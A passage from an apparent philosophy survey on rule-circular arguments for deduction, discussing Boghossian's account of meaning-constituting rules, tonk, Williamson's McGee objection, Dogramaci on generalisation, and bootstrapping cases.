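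A more radical proposal is that "this follows from that" states no fact and only expresses the speaker's acceptance of norms that permit the inference. There would then be nothing to justify. But the norms have to be general, and working out what they permit in a particular case requires modus ponens. Quine had already found this difficulty in the view that logic is true by convention.

### Begging the question and keeping bad company

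Boghossian finds two faults in premise-circular arguments. Anyone who gives one begs the question by assuming the claim they were supposed to justify. And since anyone can construct such an argument for any claim, a policy of accepting them would mean accepting absurd claims. Boghossian calls this second fault the problem of bad company, and asks whether rule-circular arguments have the same faults.

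The charge of begging the question raises two difficulties for Boghossian. First, if a person's right to use modus ponens came from a justified belief that the rule is valid, she would already have to be justified in believing the conclusion of her argument for the rule before she could take the step that leads to it. Boghossian therefore has to find another source for the right. Second, he has to explain how an argument could justify a belief without being able to persuade anyone who doubts it.

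Bad company looks less threatening at first, because permission to use a rule does not guarantee that one can find premises from which the rule yields its own validity. In practice they are easy to find. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules:

- From "A", infer "A tonk B".
- From "A tonk B", infer "B".

Someone who follows both rules can get from "it is day" to "it is day tonk the sea is dry", and from there to "the sea is dry". They can get from anything to anything. Yet a person who already reasons this way can defend the first rule in seven lines, in a derivation that Boghossian credits to the philosopher Crispin Wright:

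1. "P tonk Q" is true if and only if "P" is true tonk "Q" is true. (The meaning of "tonk")
2. P. (Assumption)
3. "P" is true. (From 2)
4. "P" is true tonk "Q" is true. (From 3, *by the first rule for "tonk"*)
5. "P tonk Q" is true. (From 1 and 4)
6. P tonk Q. (From 5)
7. If P, then P tonk Q. (From 2 to 6, dropping the assumption)

Line 1 gives the meaning of "tonk" by using "tonk", just as logicians give the meaning of "or" by using "or". Line 7 amounts to the claim that the first rule preserves truth. The second rule can be defended in the same way. Suppose P tonk Q. Then, by line 1, "P" is true tonk "Q" is true, and by the second rule, "Q" is true. Therefore, if P tonk Q, then Q.

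An even shorter example comes from Marcus Giaquinto. Let R be the rule that from any statement whatever, one may infer that all snow is white. To defend R, pick any statement P:

1. P. (Assumption)
2. All snow is white. (From 1, *by R*)
3. If P, then all snow is white. (From 1 and 2, dropping the assumption)

Since P could be anything, R supposedly never leads from truth to falsehood. This pattern works for almost any rule that people may use while reasoning from an assumption. They assume the rule's premises, apply the rule, and drop the assumption to get the statement that if the premises are true, the conclusion is too. So knowing that a rule-circular argument could in principle fail is not much comfort.

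Susan Haack had already made the point with a more familiar fallacy in 1976, in a paper that shares its title with Dummett's *The Justification of Deduction*. Her argument closely parallels the truth-table argument for modus ponens, but it defends affirming the consequent, the step from "if A then B" and "B" to "A". Set out in lines, it runs:

1. "If A then B" is true and "B" is true. (Assumption)
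2. If "if A then B" is true, then "B" is true. (From 1, since "B" is true)
3. If "A" is true, then if "if A then B" is true, "B" is true. (From the truth table)
4. "A" is true. (From 2 and 3, *by affirming the consequent*)

Line 3 has the form "if p then q", where p is "'A' is true" and q is the whole of line 2. Since line 2 is q, affirming the consequent gives p. The argument relies on a correct reading of the truth table and has no false premise. Its only fault is that it uses the rule it defends. Anyone who accepts the truth-table argument has agreed that this can be harmless, so they need some way to distinguish the two arguments.

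### Rules that give words their meaning

Boghossian looks for it in an account of how logical words get their meanings. According to conceptual role semantics, "if" means what it does because of the inferences in which people use it. Only some of these inferences fix the meaning, and Boghossian calls the rules behind them meaning-constituting. The word then means whatever logical concept would make those inferences truth-preserving, if there is one. From this he derives two principles:

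- **(L)** If a rule is genuinely meaning-constituting for a person, that person is entitled to infer by it without first having justified it.
- **(RC)** A person's rule-circular argument for a rule can justify their belief that the rule preserves truth, provided that the rule is genuinely meaning-constituting for them.

Boghossian defends (L) by arguing that someone without the disposition to use modus ponens would not have the concept "if", and so could not even wonder whether modus ponens is valid. He thinks it makes little sense to demand that people justify a disposition before they have any thoughts they could use to justify it. According to (L), people are entitled to reason by modus ponens because the rule helps give "if" its meaning, so someone who uses the rule in arguing for modus ponens need not already be relying on the conclusion.

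(L) requires only that a rule be meaning-constituting, so a person can be entitled to use the rule without knowing that it is. Chapman (2006), in *Logic and The Limits of Explanation*, agrees with most of Boghossian's account but thinks this concedes too much. In Chapman's view, anyone who makes a meaning-constituting inference knows, at least implicitly, that it is valid. They show this knowledge by making the inference and need not add it to the argument as a premise, which would start Carroll's regress.

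(RC) excludes each of the absurd rules. Nobody learns "all" or "snow" by learning to infer "all snow is white" from any statement at all, so R does not constitute any meaning. We can tell that R is invalid because we understand "all snow is white" independently of R.

"Tonk" fails for another reason. If "A" is true and "B" is false, "A tonk B" must be true for the first rule to preserve truth and false for the second to do so. No truth table can satisfy both rules, so they give "tonk" no meaning.

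Affirming the consequent is not part of the meaning of "if" either. "If it is a dog, it is an animal" is true of a cat, and so is "it is an animal", but "it is a dog" is not. Here, though, the verdict depends on how people use the word. If a community used "if" the way we use "if and only if", affirming the consequent would preserve truth, and every line of Haack's argument would be correct. So nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a rule-circular argument is a good one. They also need to know what the speaker's words mean and which inferences give them that meaning.

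Boghossian admits that he has no general account of which rules are meaning-constituting, and says his essay issues a large IOU to the theory of meaning. His principles also don't give someone who doubts a rule a way to test it. A person who doubts modus ponens can also doubt that it helps constitute the meaning of "if". To convince her that it does, we would need an argument that itself uses modus ponens.

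### Warrants that cannot persuade

Boghossian accepts this consequence. He says philosophers are drawn to the idea that a genuine reason must be accessible to everyone. On this view, if I am justified in believing something, I should be able to move you at least partway towards believing it, provided that you understand my reason and give it similar weight. This would explain why so many philosophers have treated refuting the sceptic as a condition for knowledge.

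Boghossian thinks the case of logic shows that some warrants must be non-suasive, meaning that they justify the people who have them without being able to persuade a doubter. We cannot accept that our belief in modus ponens has no warrant, since that view undermines itself. But we also cannot see what its warrant could be unless it involves reasoning by rules as basic as modus ponens, and such reasoning will never persuade someone who doubts those rules. He suspects that our warrant for believing in other minds and an external world is also non-suasive.

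The distinction is plausible, but a person who reasons by a bad rule can also claim a warrant that outsiders are unable to appreciate. If Boghossian is right, she is mistaken because her rule, unlike ours, doesn't give a word its meaning. But each party would check this by reasoning with their own rules. *Knowledge of Logic* thus describes what separates good rule-circular arguments from bad ones without giving people an independent way to tell which kind they have. *Boghossian y los argumentos regla-circulares para la justificación de la lógica*, a critical study in Spanish, is harsher. It concludes that Boghossian's theory can explain how we come by our beliefs about rules of inference, but that vicious circularity returns when he tries to show that these beliefs are justified.

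### "Boche", "aqua" and "flurg"

Boghossian soon found that (L) was too generous, and he revised it in his half of *Blind Reasoning*, a 2003 symposium with the philosopher Timothy Williamson. The paper begins with an everyday inference: if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall; today is the 20th; so she is playing today. Boghossian asks what justifies someone in drawing that conclusion.

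Boghossian's example of Fermat's Last Theorem showed that an inference can be valid without being justified. He adds a case from the philosopher Laurence BonJour. Norman is a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. One day he finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. Most people judge that Norman's belief isn't justified, and the usual explanation is that he is irresponsible to trust such a belief.

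Boghossian concludes that some inferences must be "blind but blameless", meaning that a person makes them without any insight into their validity and does nothing irresponsible. He argues that we cannot require, for every inference, that a person be able to know by reflection that the premises support the conclusion. Suppose the concertgoer knows that all inferences by modus ponens are valid. To apply this knowledge to her own inference, she has to reason that it has the form of modus ponens and is therefore valid, which is another inference by modus ponens.

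He first suggests that an inference is blameless in this way if people must be willing to make it in order to have one of the concepts in it. Four invented or borrowed words count against the suggestion. One is "tonk", and he thinks nobody could really follow its rules, since a person prepared to infer anything from everything would no longer be inferring. The others are harder to dismiss:

| Word | What its rules let people apply it to | What its rules let people conclude from it |
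|---|---|---|
| boche | any German | that the person is cruel |
| aqua | any water | that the stuff is H₂O |
| flurg | any elliptic curve | that the curve corresponds to a modular form |

Dummett's example "boche" is an old term of abuse for Germans. Learning the word does not entitle anyone to think that Germans are cruel. Boghossian's earlier view, that a word has a meaning only if its rules can preserve truth, would make "boche" as meaningless as "tonk", but it is hard to believe that the people who used the word were expressing no thoughts.

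The rules for "aqua" and "flurg" do preserve truth, as far as anyone knows, so they satisfy even that requirement. Yet no one could discover the composition of water by adopting the word "aqua". The rules for "flurg" lead from an elliptic curve, a certain kind of equation, to the conclusion that it corresponds to a modular form, a kind of highly symmetrical function. Adopting the word "flurg" could not have proved that every elliptic curve has a corresponding modular form, which was a famous conjecture for decades. Andrew Wiles proved an important part of it on the way to Fermat's Last Theorem, and others completed the proof in 1999.

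Boghossian's diagnosis is that "aqua" and "flurg" express genuine but defective concepts. Nobody can have the concept "aqua" without believing that there is such a stuff, so people who have it can't sensibly ask whether the stuff exists. Scientific concepts are usually more cautious. A physicist's theory of neutrinos divides into two claims:

- Something fits the theory.
- If something fits the theory, neutrinos do.

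To have the concept "neutrino", a person need only accept the second claim, so a sceptical physicist can use the word to deny that neutrinos exist. "Flurg" also has a cautious version, which applies to a curve only if the curve has some property that all elliptic curves have and that only things corresponding to modular forms have. A mathematician who wanted to call an elliptic curve flurg in this sense would first need reason to believe the conjecture.

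Boghossian holds that people ought to use the cautious version of a concept whenever one is available. The cautious version always begins with an "if", so none is available for "if" itself, at least for a thinker who has no more basic way of expressing conditions. Such a thinker must either reason by modus ponens or do without conditional thoughts. The revised principle entitles people to the rules written into any *non-defective* concept, and "if" expresses such a concept because no cautious version was available to them.

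This handles the awkward words but changes what the defence establishes. Wright (2023), in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, points out that showing an inference is not irresponsible falls short of showing that it passes on a reason to believe its conclusion. He also asks why a responsible reasoner should not have to check her own concepts once people learn that concepts can be defective. Boghossian expressly leaves open whether an inference must be valid to justify its conclusion, and confines himself to blamelessness. This matters for bad company because a creature whose only way of expressing conditions came with an invalid rule would also have had no alternative, and we might excuse it without thinking that its conclusions were justified.

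### Whether meaning does the explaining

Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, are willing to suppose that some principle like Boghossian's picks out the right rules, but they deny that it explains why those rules are the right ones. If every meaning-constituting rule came with an entitlement, one might treat the connection between meaning and justification as basic. But the rules for "flurg" come with no entitlement, so something else must separate the concepts that confer one from those that don't.

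In Boghossian's revised account, they find three principles that serve this purpose: people deserve blame for closing off questions that should stay open, they don't deserve blame for what they could not have avoided, and blameless ways of forming beliefs are justified. None of these principles refers to meaning, and there is no obvious reason to apply them only to meaning-constituting rules.

Other restrictions have problems too. In 1961 the logician Nuel Belnap proposed that the rules for a new word should not let people derive anything new in their existing vocabulary. "Tonk" fails this test. But Schechter and Enoch observe that "flurg" passes when the background is classical mathematics, since mathematicians can now prove the conjecture without the word. The classical rules for "not" fail the test when added to the rules for "if" and "or".

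Schechter and Enoch also want an explanation that covers more than deduction. People rely on memory, and they infer that a hypothesis is probably true because it explains the evidence best. Any argument for trusting these methods seems to use them, just as an argument for modus ponens uses modus ponens. But a person could have the concept of explanation without being disposed to accept the best one, and a young child can be justified in trusting her memory without having the concept of memory. The same goes for some of the methods philosophers use. Schechter and Enoch report that Boghossian suggested in reply that one has to show that a method is justified, not that it is reliable, and that an argument for this may not need the method itself, except in the case of modus ponens. They answer that to justify a belief is to argue for the belief, not for the claim that one is justified in holding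 it. By the same reasoning, to justify a method is to argue that it tends to lead to truth.

A further objection is that we are sometimes obliged to use modus ponens, not merely permitted to. Someone who believes that the bridge is closed if the river is high, and that the river is high, and who is about to drive there, ought to conclude that the bridge is closed. If the most we can say for modus ponens is that using it is blameless, then failing to use it might be blameless too. Boghossian suggested to Schechter and Enoch that the rule behind "if" might really be a prohibition on believing "p" and "if p then q" while rejecting "q". They reply that he would then need a separate account of why we may infer "q", and that this would still not explain why we are obliged to respect the prohibition.

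They also question the case for (L). Even if nobody can ask whether modus ponens is justified without already using it, it doesn't follow that someone who uses it and asks the question needs no answer.

Enoch and Schechter's own proposal is pragmatic. Rational beings have to explain the world, decide what to do, and think at all. If success in one of these projects requires a basic method of reasoning, we are justified in using that method. This would cover memory and inference to the best explanation as well as modus ponens. It would exclude "tonk", whose rules allow anything to be inferred from anything, because someone who reasoned that way would be unable to explain the world or decide what to do. It would also explain why we are obliged to use the justified methods, since the projects that require them are not optional.

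Schechter and Enoch admit that they have details to fill in, including which projects reason requires of us. Working out what a project needs will also take much inference, so their account is no more help to a sceptic than Boghossian's. Their criticism seems right about how "Blind Reasoning" explains entitlement, which is mostly by appeal to what a thinker could not avoid. But it need not defeat the defence of rule-circular arguments. If people are entitled to use modus ponens because they can't inquire without it, that entitlement would also cover the step by modus ponens in the truth-table argument.

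### Understanding "if" while rejecting modus ponens

Williamson's objection is more fundamental, since he denies that any rule is meaning-constituting in Boghossian's sense. In his half of the symposium, he argues that people can fully understand a word while rejecting the inferences that supposedly define it. If he is right, no rule satisfies (RC), so (RC) excludes modus ponens as well as "tonk".

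His best-known example is a real person. In 1985 the logician Vann McGee published what he took to be counterexamples to modus ponens. *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011), a set of course notes on Williamson's book *The Philosophy of Philosophy*, reprints one of them. Shortly before the American presidential election of 1980, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe both of these statements:

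- If a Republican wins, then if it is not Reagan who wins, it will be Anderson.
- A Republican will win.

They should have concluded by modus ponens that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. But they had no reason to believe this, because if Reagan lost, Carter would almost certainly win. Most logicians think that something other than modus ponens is at fault. Williamson is willing to agree, because his point holds even if McGee is wrong. McGee is a distinguished logician who writes fluent English, so it would be absurd to claim that he doesn't know what "if" means.

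Boghossian answers that understanding requires only a disposition to make the inference, which a person can have without always acting on it. McGee is presumably still inclined to use modus ponens and holds back for theoretical reasons. Williamson replied that an expert might in time lose even the disposition. Boghossian (2020), in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, discusses this case using a character called Vanna, who has come to reject the rule for inferring "p" from "p and q".

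Boghossian separates two ways in which Vanna could reject the rule. She might decide that it breaks down in some remote area such as quantum mechanics, while still finding it compelling when she considers it on its own. She would then understand "and" as we do, and her case would be no counterexample. Or she might find it not at all plausible that if Mary ate the apple and the pear, she ate the apple. In that case, Boghossian says, we may well doubt that she means by "and" what we mean. Her expertise doesn't settle the matter, because an expert can come to use a word for a different concept, as Einstein did with "simultaneity" in his theory of relativity. Boghossian challenges Williamson to describe a child with no theories about logic who masters "and" from the start while finding the inference not at all plausible.

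Williamson thinks this underrates what Vanna can still do. She remembers finding the inference compelling, expects other people to make it, and can explain to them why she thinks they are wrong. She feels that she has overcome a common fallacy. In a further reply, in Boghossian and Williamson's *Boghossian on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori Once Again* (2020), he compares her to a student of mathematics who gradually stops being tempted by a certain kind of mistake.

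The comparison shows that a person can lose an immediate inclination through learning. It is harder to say whether she can lose this one and keep the concept, because losing the temptation to make a mistake doesn't normally cast doubt on anyone's understanding, whereas Vanna's understanding is in question here. Neither philosopher has a criterion for sameness of concepts that the other accepts.

The philosopher Paolo Casalegno had offered a case closer to what Boghossian asks for, and Boghossian first answered it in *Inferentialism and the Epistemology of Logic* (2012). In this case, another woman named Mary has a disability that prevents her from making any inferences, but she can look at a scene and correctly report that the box is red and the book is blue. Casalegno thought that she surely knows what "and" means.

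Boghossian replies that she may have some grasp of the word but lacks the full mastery he is concerned with. He also doubts that the recipe works for other words, since it is unclear what it would mean to use "if" competently to describe a visible scene. That seems a good point, because modus ponens is the rule that matters most here, and it is hard to imagine what someone who never used it would be doing with conditionals.

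Wright, who chaired the original session in 2003, thinks the long argument about dispositions was unnecessary. A person can know how a word's rules require her to use it without being disposed to use it that way. For example, someone who knows what an insult means may refuse to say it. But speakers ought to follow the rules for their words unless they have a reason not to. So the rules that define "if" could still make modus ponens a responsible inference for anyone with no special objection to it, even if McGee understands "if" and rejects modus ponens. Wright adds that this shows only that the inference is not irresponsible and does not fully explain how it justifies a conclusion.

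Boghossian later became less confident that meaning alone could explain a priori justification. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) warned that a correct account of inference threatened to undermine his concept-based explanation. In Boghossian and Williamson's *Debating the A Priori* (2020), which collects the two philosophers' exchange, he changes his view substantially and says that a theory of a priori justification must appeal to intuitions. He now understands an intuition as a state in which something seems true, prior to any inclination to judge that it is. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line still looks longer even after a person learns that the two are equal, and he thinks that some false principles of mathematics go on seeming true in a similar way. Williamson says that when he introspects, he finds only inclinations to judge.

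If intuition could directly justify the belief that modus ponens is valid, nobody would need a rule-circular argument for it. But by Boghossian's own reasoning in 2003, even someone with a perfect insight into the validity of modus ponens would still have to apply that insight to the inference in front of her. Unless she was already entitled to infer without consulting the insight, applying it would require another inference that needed justifying in the same way, which is the regress Achilles faces in Lewis Carroll's dialogue.

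## Whether a rule-circular argument adds any support

Even if Boghossian is right that people may reason by modus ponens before they have a justified belief that it is valid, it doesn't follow that they gain anything by using the rule to argue for itself. Someone could be entitled to take every step of such an argument and still have no more reason to believe the conclusion than she had at the start. Dogramaci argues that this is what happens. He objects to the end of the argument, where the reasoner generalises from one arbitrary case to all cases, rather than to the step by modus ponens.

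### Two arguments with the same shape

Dogramaci imagines a reasoner called Sasha, who can reason by modus ponens, knows when an "if" statement is true, and wonders whether modus ponens is valid. An interpretation, in the sense she needs, assigns meanings to words such as "day" and "light" but leaves the logical words alone. A rule is valid if every interpretation that makes its premises true also makes its conclusion true. Sasha reasons as follows, in what Dogramaci calls Argument MP:

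1. Let a, b and c be arbitrary propositions of the forms "P", "if P then Q" and "Q", and let I be an arbitrary interpretation that makes a and b true. (Assumption)
2. If I makes a true, then I makes c true. (From the meaning of "if")
3. I does make a true, so I makes c true. (*By modus ponens*)
4. If I makes a and b true, then I makes c true. (From 1 to 3, dropping the assumption)
5. Since the case was arbitrary, every interpretation that makes premises of these forms true makes the conclusion true. So modus ponens is valid.

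Next she considers statistical inference, the rule that takes one from "m is an F" and "99.999% of Fs are Gs" to "m is a G", provided that one has no independent reason to doubt the conclusion. This is a sensible rule. If 99.999% of a factory's fuses work and you pick one up, you can reasonably conclude that it works. To find out whether the rule is also valid, Sasha treats "99.999% of" as a logical expression with a fixed meaning and constructs Argument SI:

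1. Let a, b and c be arbitrary propositions of the forms "m is an F", "99.999% of Fs are Gs" and "m is a G", and let I be an arbitrary interpretation that makes a and b true. (Assumption)
2. Under I, m is one of the things that "F" applies to, and "G" applies to 99.999% of those things. (From the meanings of a and b)
3. So "G" applies to m under I, which means that I makes c true. (*By statistical inference*)
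4. If I makes a and b true, then I makes c true. (From 1 to 3, dropping the assumption)
5. Since the case was arbitrary, every interpretation that makes premises of these forms true makes the conclusion true. So statistical inference is valid.

But statistical inference is not valid. From the true premises that Ringo Starr is a person and that 99.999% of people are not Ringo Starr, it leads to the false conclusion that Ringo Starr is not Ringo Starr. Sasha has not thought of this example, and each step she takes looks as good as the matching step in Argument MP.

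Her pattern of reasoning would also prove that an honest and careful witness is infallible, even though no figure like 99.999% indicates that there are exceptions. She would suppose that the witness has said something, infer that it is true, drop the supposition, and generalise to everything the witness ever says.

Argument SI is more troublesome than the defence of "tonk" because people are entitled to use its rule. Boghossian's principle (RC) would still exclude it, since nobody has to reason this way to understand percentages, but that doesn't explain where Sasha goes wrong.

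### The step that fails

Dogramaci goes through the steps in turn and finds that only step 5 is left to question. Step 1 is only an assumption, and step 2 relies on Sasha's knowledge of what the words mean. Step 3 uses a reasonable rule before she has any belief about its validity, which defenders of rule-circular arguments have to allow. Step 4 is acceptable if step 3 is. If you know that 99% of little boys like chocolate, you can reasonably conclude that if Joey is a little boy, he likes chocolate.

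Logic textbooks permit a step like this whenever the case is arbitrary, which means roughly that the reasoner has assumed nothing about it that isn't true of every case in the range. Sasha meets this condition in both arguments. The condition is enough in a logic class because all the other rules there are valid. Outside the classroom, people also use reasonable rules that sometimes fail, so they need a stricter condition.

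Dogramaci proposes that a person may generalise only if she bases the step partly on rationally taking her earlier reasoning to preserve truth in every case she is generalising to. A student who proves something about all natural numbers has to recognise that the steps would work for any natural number, but she does not need the concept of logical validity. Sasha, however, is generalising to all interpretations, and a rule that preserves truth in all interpretations is valid by definition. So to reach step 5 of Argument MP, she must already have a justification for believing that modus ponens is valid.

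This is why Dogramaci calls Argument MP redundant at best. He doesn't think Sasha does anything irrational if she has that justification from another source, and she may even settle her doubts while working through the steps. But her conclusion relies on a justification she already had, and the argument adds nothing to it. In Argument SI she has no such justification, which explains why that argument seems so much more absurd.

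He also partly explains why generalising should be so demanding. Suppose Sasha reasoned about 100,000 cases one at a time and then joined the results with "and". If she had a 99.999% chance of being right about each, independently of the others, her chance of being right about all would be about 37%. To be confident of the general claim, she has to recognise all at once that her reasoning works for every case.

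She also cannot easily avoid generalising. She could assume that modus ponens has a counterexample and derive a contradiction, but the conclusion that nothing is a counterexample is itself a general claim, and the same method would again "prove" statistical inference valid. She could stop at the pattern "if P, and if P then Q, then Q", with P and Q as blanks, but a pattern with blanks doesn't state that the rule is valid. Or she could derive the result in a formal system whose only rule is modus ponens. But the axioms of such a system include general statements, and she would have to generalise to justify those.

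### Does generalising require a belief about validity?

A defender of Argument MP could agree that Sasha must be sensitive to some difference between the two arguments but deny that the difference has to be validity. She treats the two rules differently when a conclusion turns out to be false. On learning that m is Ringo Starr, she keeps both statistical premises and rejects the conclusion, whereas with modus ponens she gives up a premise. In Dogramaci's own example, someone believes that George is crying and that if he is crying he is unhappy, then discovers that he is happily rehearsing for a play. This person doesn't go on believing both premises while denying that George is unhappy.

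So perhaps people are entitled to generalise only from steps they treat in the second way. This condition would allow Argument MP and block Argument SI. A reasoner could satisfy it through her habits, without any opinion about validity.

Dogramaci considers a related proposal, that Sasha must recognise that no further information consistent with her premises would upset the inference. He objects that modus ponens can be upset too, for example if she is persuaded that she has taken a drug that makes bad inferences look good. He adds that anyone who can recognise which statements are consistent can already recognise which inferences are valid. These objections are weaker against a condition about habits. Believing that she has taken the drug gives Sasha a reason to stop drawing conclusions, but no reason to think that the premises are true and the conclusion false. And she can have the habit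 without sorting statements into consistent and inconsistent sets.

His restriction is also demanding for ordinary students. Someone who proves a theorem about all triangles must first have a rational attitude to the claim that her steps work for all triangles. That is a general claim too, and she can't have reached it by the kind of generalisation it is supposed to support. Dogramaci accepts that people recognise such claims directly, but a defender of rule-circular arguments doesn't have to accept this.

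But the reply has a weakness. A person who habitually affirms the consequent might also give up a premise whenever she finds that a conclusion is false. She could then generalise from her bad rule, unless something like (RC) stopped her. Wright (2018), in *Logical Non-Cognitivism*, also doubts that anyone can generalise out of habit alone. The words "this one is F, so everything is F" could express a proof, a rash induction from a single case, or a guess at the best explanation. Wright thinks the step is a proper generalisation because the reasoner takes her steps to be good whichever case she had chosen. Once she considers whether they are, she is considering whether her rules are valid, and she is no longer reasoning "blindly" in Boghossian's sense.

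Wright seems right that Sasha needs some view about her steps. It is less clear that she needs a prior *justification* for that view, rather than an entitlement like the one Boghossian gives her to use modus ponens. Dogramaci insists on a rational attitude because otherwise someone with an irrational faith in statistical inference could use Argument SI to make that faith rational. This is a good reason to require more than belief, but an entitlement restricted to suitable rules might be enough. The objection therefore gives Boghossian a reason to say more about entitlement but doesn't quite refute him. It also doesn't apply to an argument that one particular inference by modus ponens preserves truth, since such an argument doesn't generalise.

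### When an argument passes on no support

Some everyday arguments also seem to need their own conclusions. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, discusses a wall that looks red. If the wall is red, it follows that it is not a white wall with red light shining on it. But a white wall under red light would look the same. Plausibly, you are justified in believing that the wall is red only if you already have some reason to rule out trick lighting. If so, the inference can't give you your first reason to rule it out.

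Philosophers call this a failure of transmission of warrant, where "warrant" is a broad term for whatever supports a belief. You may well have a warrant for the conclusion, but it didn't come from the argument. Dogramaci makes a similar complaint about Argument MP, except that he thinks Sasha needs the conclusion to take a step, whereas you need it to accept a premise.

Ebert (2005), in *Transmission of warrant-failure and the notion of epistemic analyticity*, makes the charge against Boghossian, but against a different argument. In papers from the 1990s, Boghossian tried to explain how people could learn that their logic is valid from knowing what their words mean. Applied to "and", the argument is:

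1. If "and" is to mean what it does, then the inference from "P and Q" to "P" has to be valid.
2. "And" means what it does.
3. So the inference from "P and Q" to "P" is valid.

The first premise assumes that people implicitly define "and" by accepting certain rules for it. Ebert explicitly sets aside whether rule-circular arguments can justify anything. This argument isn't rule-circular, since it uses modus ponens to defend a rule for "and". Baker notes in *Boghossian's Implicit Definition Template* that it becomes rule-circular if the word defined is "if" and the rule defended is modus ponens.

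Ebert first observes that the conclusion is about a piece of language. A Chinese friend could assure you that a rule written in Chinese is valid, and you might believe this without knowing which rule it was. You have to understand the words to get from the statement about them to knowledge of the rule itself. But Boghossian also held that a person who understands a basic logical principle is thereby justified in accepting it. So anyone who understands enough to complete the argument already has a warrant for its conclusion.

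In Boghossian's defense, Baker suggests that understanding the principle might only make the argument *available*, so that a person gets the justification when she actually draws the inference. That seems a fair reading of what Boghossian meant, and on that reading Ebert's charge fails. Baker still thinks that the argument begs the question in a subtler way. Regardless, by 2003 Boghossian could no longer use the argument for modus ponens, because examples such as "boche" had convinced him that rules can give a word a meaning without being valid.

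Ebert's reasoning applies to arguments that start from premises about how "if" got its meaning, so it doesn't carry over to the truth-table argument. The main premise there states when an "if" statement is true, which Sasha could know before asking whether modus ponens is valid. If her argument fails to transmit warrant, the problem is probably how she infers the conclusion from that premise.

### A gauge checked against its own readings

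The philosopher William Alston gave the name "epistemic circularity" to arguments that defend the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* gives his main example. You list many beliefs that people formed by using their senses, note that each belief was true, and conclude that sense perception is reliable. But you had to use your senses to find out whether the beliefs were true. This resembles rule-circularity, except that a rule-circular argument uses the rule it defends to make an inference, not as a source of premises.

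Alston argued that such an argument can justify its conclusion. If a belief is justified whenever it comes from a reliable source, and perception is reliable, then the premises are justified and can support the conclusion. Alston admitted that this helps little in deciding what to trust, because a crystal-ball gazer can also say that if her ball is reliable, its record will show that it is.

Jonathan Vogel illustrated the difficulty with the case of Roxanne, whose car has a reliable fuel gauge. In Barnett's retelling, she has no reason to think the gauge is reliable and no other way to check the fuel level. On the first day it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and infers that the gauge is correct. She does the same on each of the next nine days, whatever the reading. She then concludes from ten correct readings out of ten that the gauge is reliable. Vogel called this procedure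 bootstrapping. Most philosophers agree that it gives her no reason to trust the gauge, but it is hard to say why.

The final induction is not essential. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum supposes that Roxanne knows the gauge is either always right or always wrong. She could then "discover" from a single reading that it is always right.

Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know that the source is reliable. Boghossian's account similarly lets people use modus ponens before they know that it is valid. If Sasha can use modus ponens to establish that modus ponens is valid, it is fair to ask why Roxanne can't use the gauge to establish that the gauge is reliable.

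Barnett thinks the problem with Roxanne's procedure is that she had no right to trust the gauge about anything on the first day, including the fuel, rather than that the procedure is circular. He compares her to Raymond, a visitor to an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight and believes him when he says yes, but he would have had no better reason to believe the stranger on any other subject.

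This is persuasive about gauges and strangers, because a driver can check a gauge with a dipstick and a visitor can test a stranger with a question whose answer he knows. But nobody can check every rule of inference before using any, as Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise illustrates. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, argues that blocking bootstrapping in this way over-intellectualises knowledge in general. Bradley (2014), in *A Relevant Alternatives Solution to the Bootstrapping and Self-Knowledge Problems*, defends another approach, on which knowing something requires ruling out only the relevant alternatives. While Roxanne is reading the gauge, for instance, the relevant alternatives might be different amounts of fuel. When she asks whether the gauge is right, a faulty gauge becomes a relevant alternative, and she has done nothing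 to rule it out. As Titelbaum explains, the drawback of this kind of answer is that Roxanne could be justified in some beliefs without being justified in believing what they obviously entail.

### Checks that could not have failed

Titelbaum suggests a different diagnosis, based on the old idea that if an investigation can't undermine a claim, it can't support the claim either. He gives the example of a King who has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The King orders the jester to entertain the court with stories of his conquests, telling true ones if he has had any and inventing convincing ones if he hasn't. The jester is in fact a ladies' man, and every story he tells is true. But the King has learned nothing about whether the jester is a ladies' man, because he would have heard much the same stories if the jester weren't one.

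In Titelbaum's terms, an investigation of a claim is a "no-lose investigation" if three conditions hold at the start:

- The person has no justification for believing the claim.
- She knows that the investigation will not give her a justification for believing that the claim is false.
- She knows that if the claim is true, she will end up with a justification for believing it.

He argues that no correct theory of justification allows such investigations, except in a few special cases such as those involving memory loss. Roxanne's procedure would be such an investigation if it worked, since she can predict that she will find the gauge correct every day.

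Sasha can also predict how Argument MP will end, because it contains no search for counterexamples and she will use modus ponens at step 3 whether or not it is a good rule. Such a result gives little support by itself, since Haack's parallel defence of affirming the consequent, an invalid rule, succeeds equally well with the same truth table. Argument MP gives no support to its conclusion if we apply the simple principle that a check must be able to fail.

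In the exact definition, Titelbaum counts a person as having a justification if she has adequate resources for one, even if she has never used them. If Sasha's understanding of "if" and her entitlement to modus ponens are adequate resources, she had a justification before she began. Her investigation then fails to meet the first condition, so the ban doesn't apply. But the argument then only spells out a justification she already had. This may be useful to her, as it would be to a student who had never worked it out, but it isn't a new source of support.

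A more demanding check is to search the truth table for a counterexample. Modus ponens has none, but affirming the consequent has one in the third row, where "if A then B" and B are true but A is false. This check also relies on logic, but modus ponens could have failed it, and someone who habitually affirms the consequent could use it to discover her mistake.

"Tonk" shows that the possibility of a bad verdict is not enough for a good one to add support. The seven-line defence of its first rule always succeeds, which the simple principle rightly counts against it. But a person who reasons with "tonk" can also go from "it is day" to "it is day tonk this rule is invalid", and from there to "this rule is invalid". A bad verdict was therefore possible, but a good one still gives no support, because neither depends on whether the rule preserves truth.

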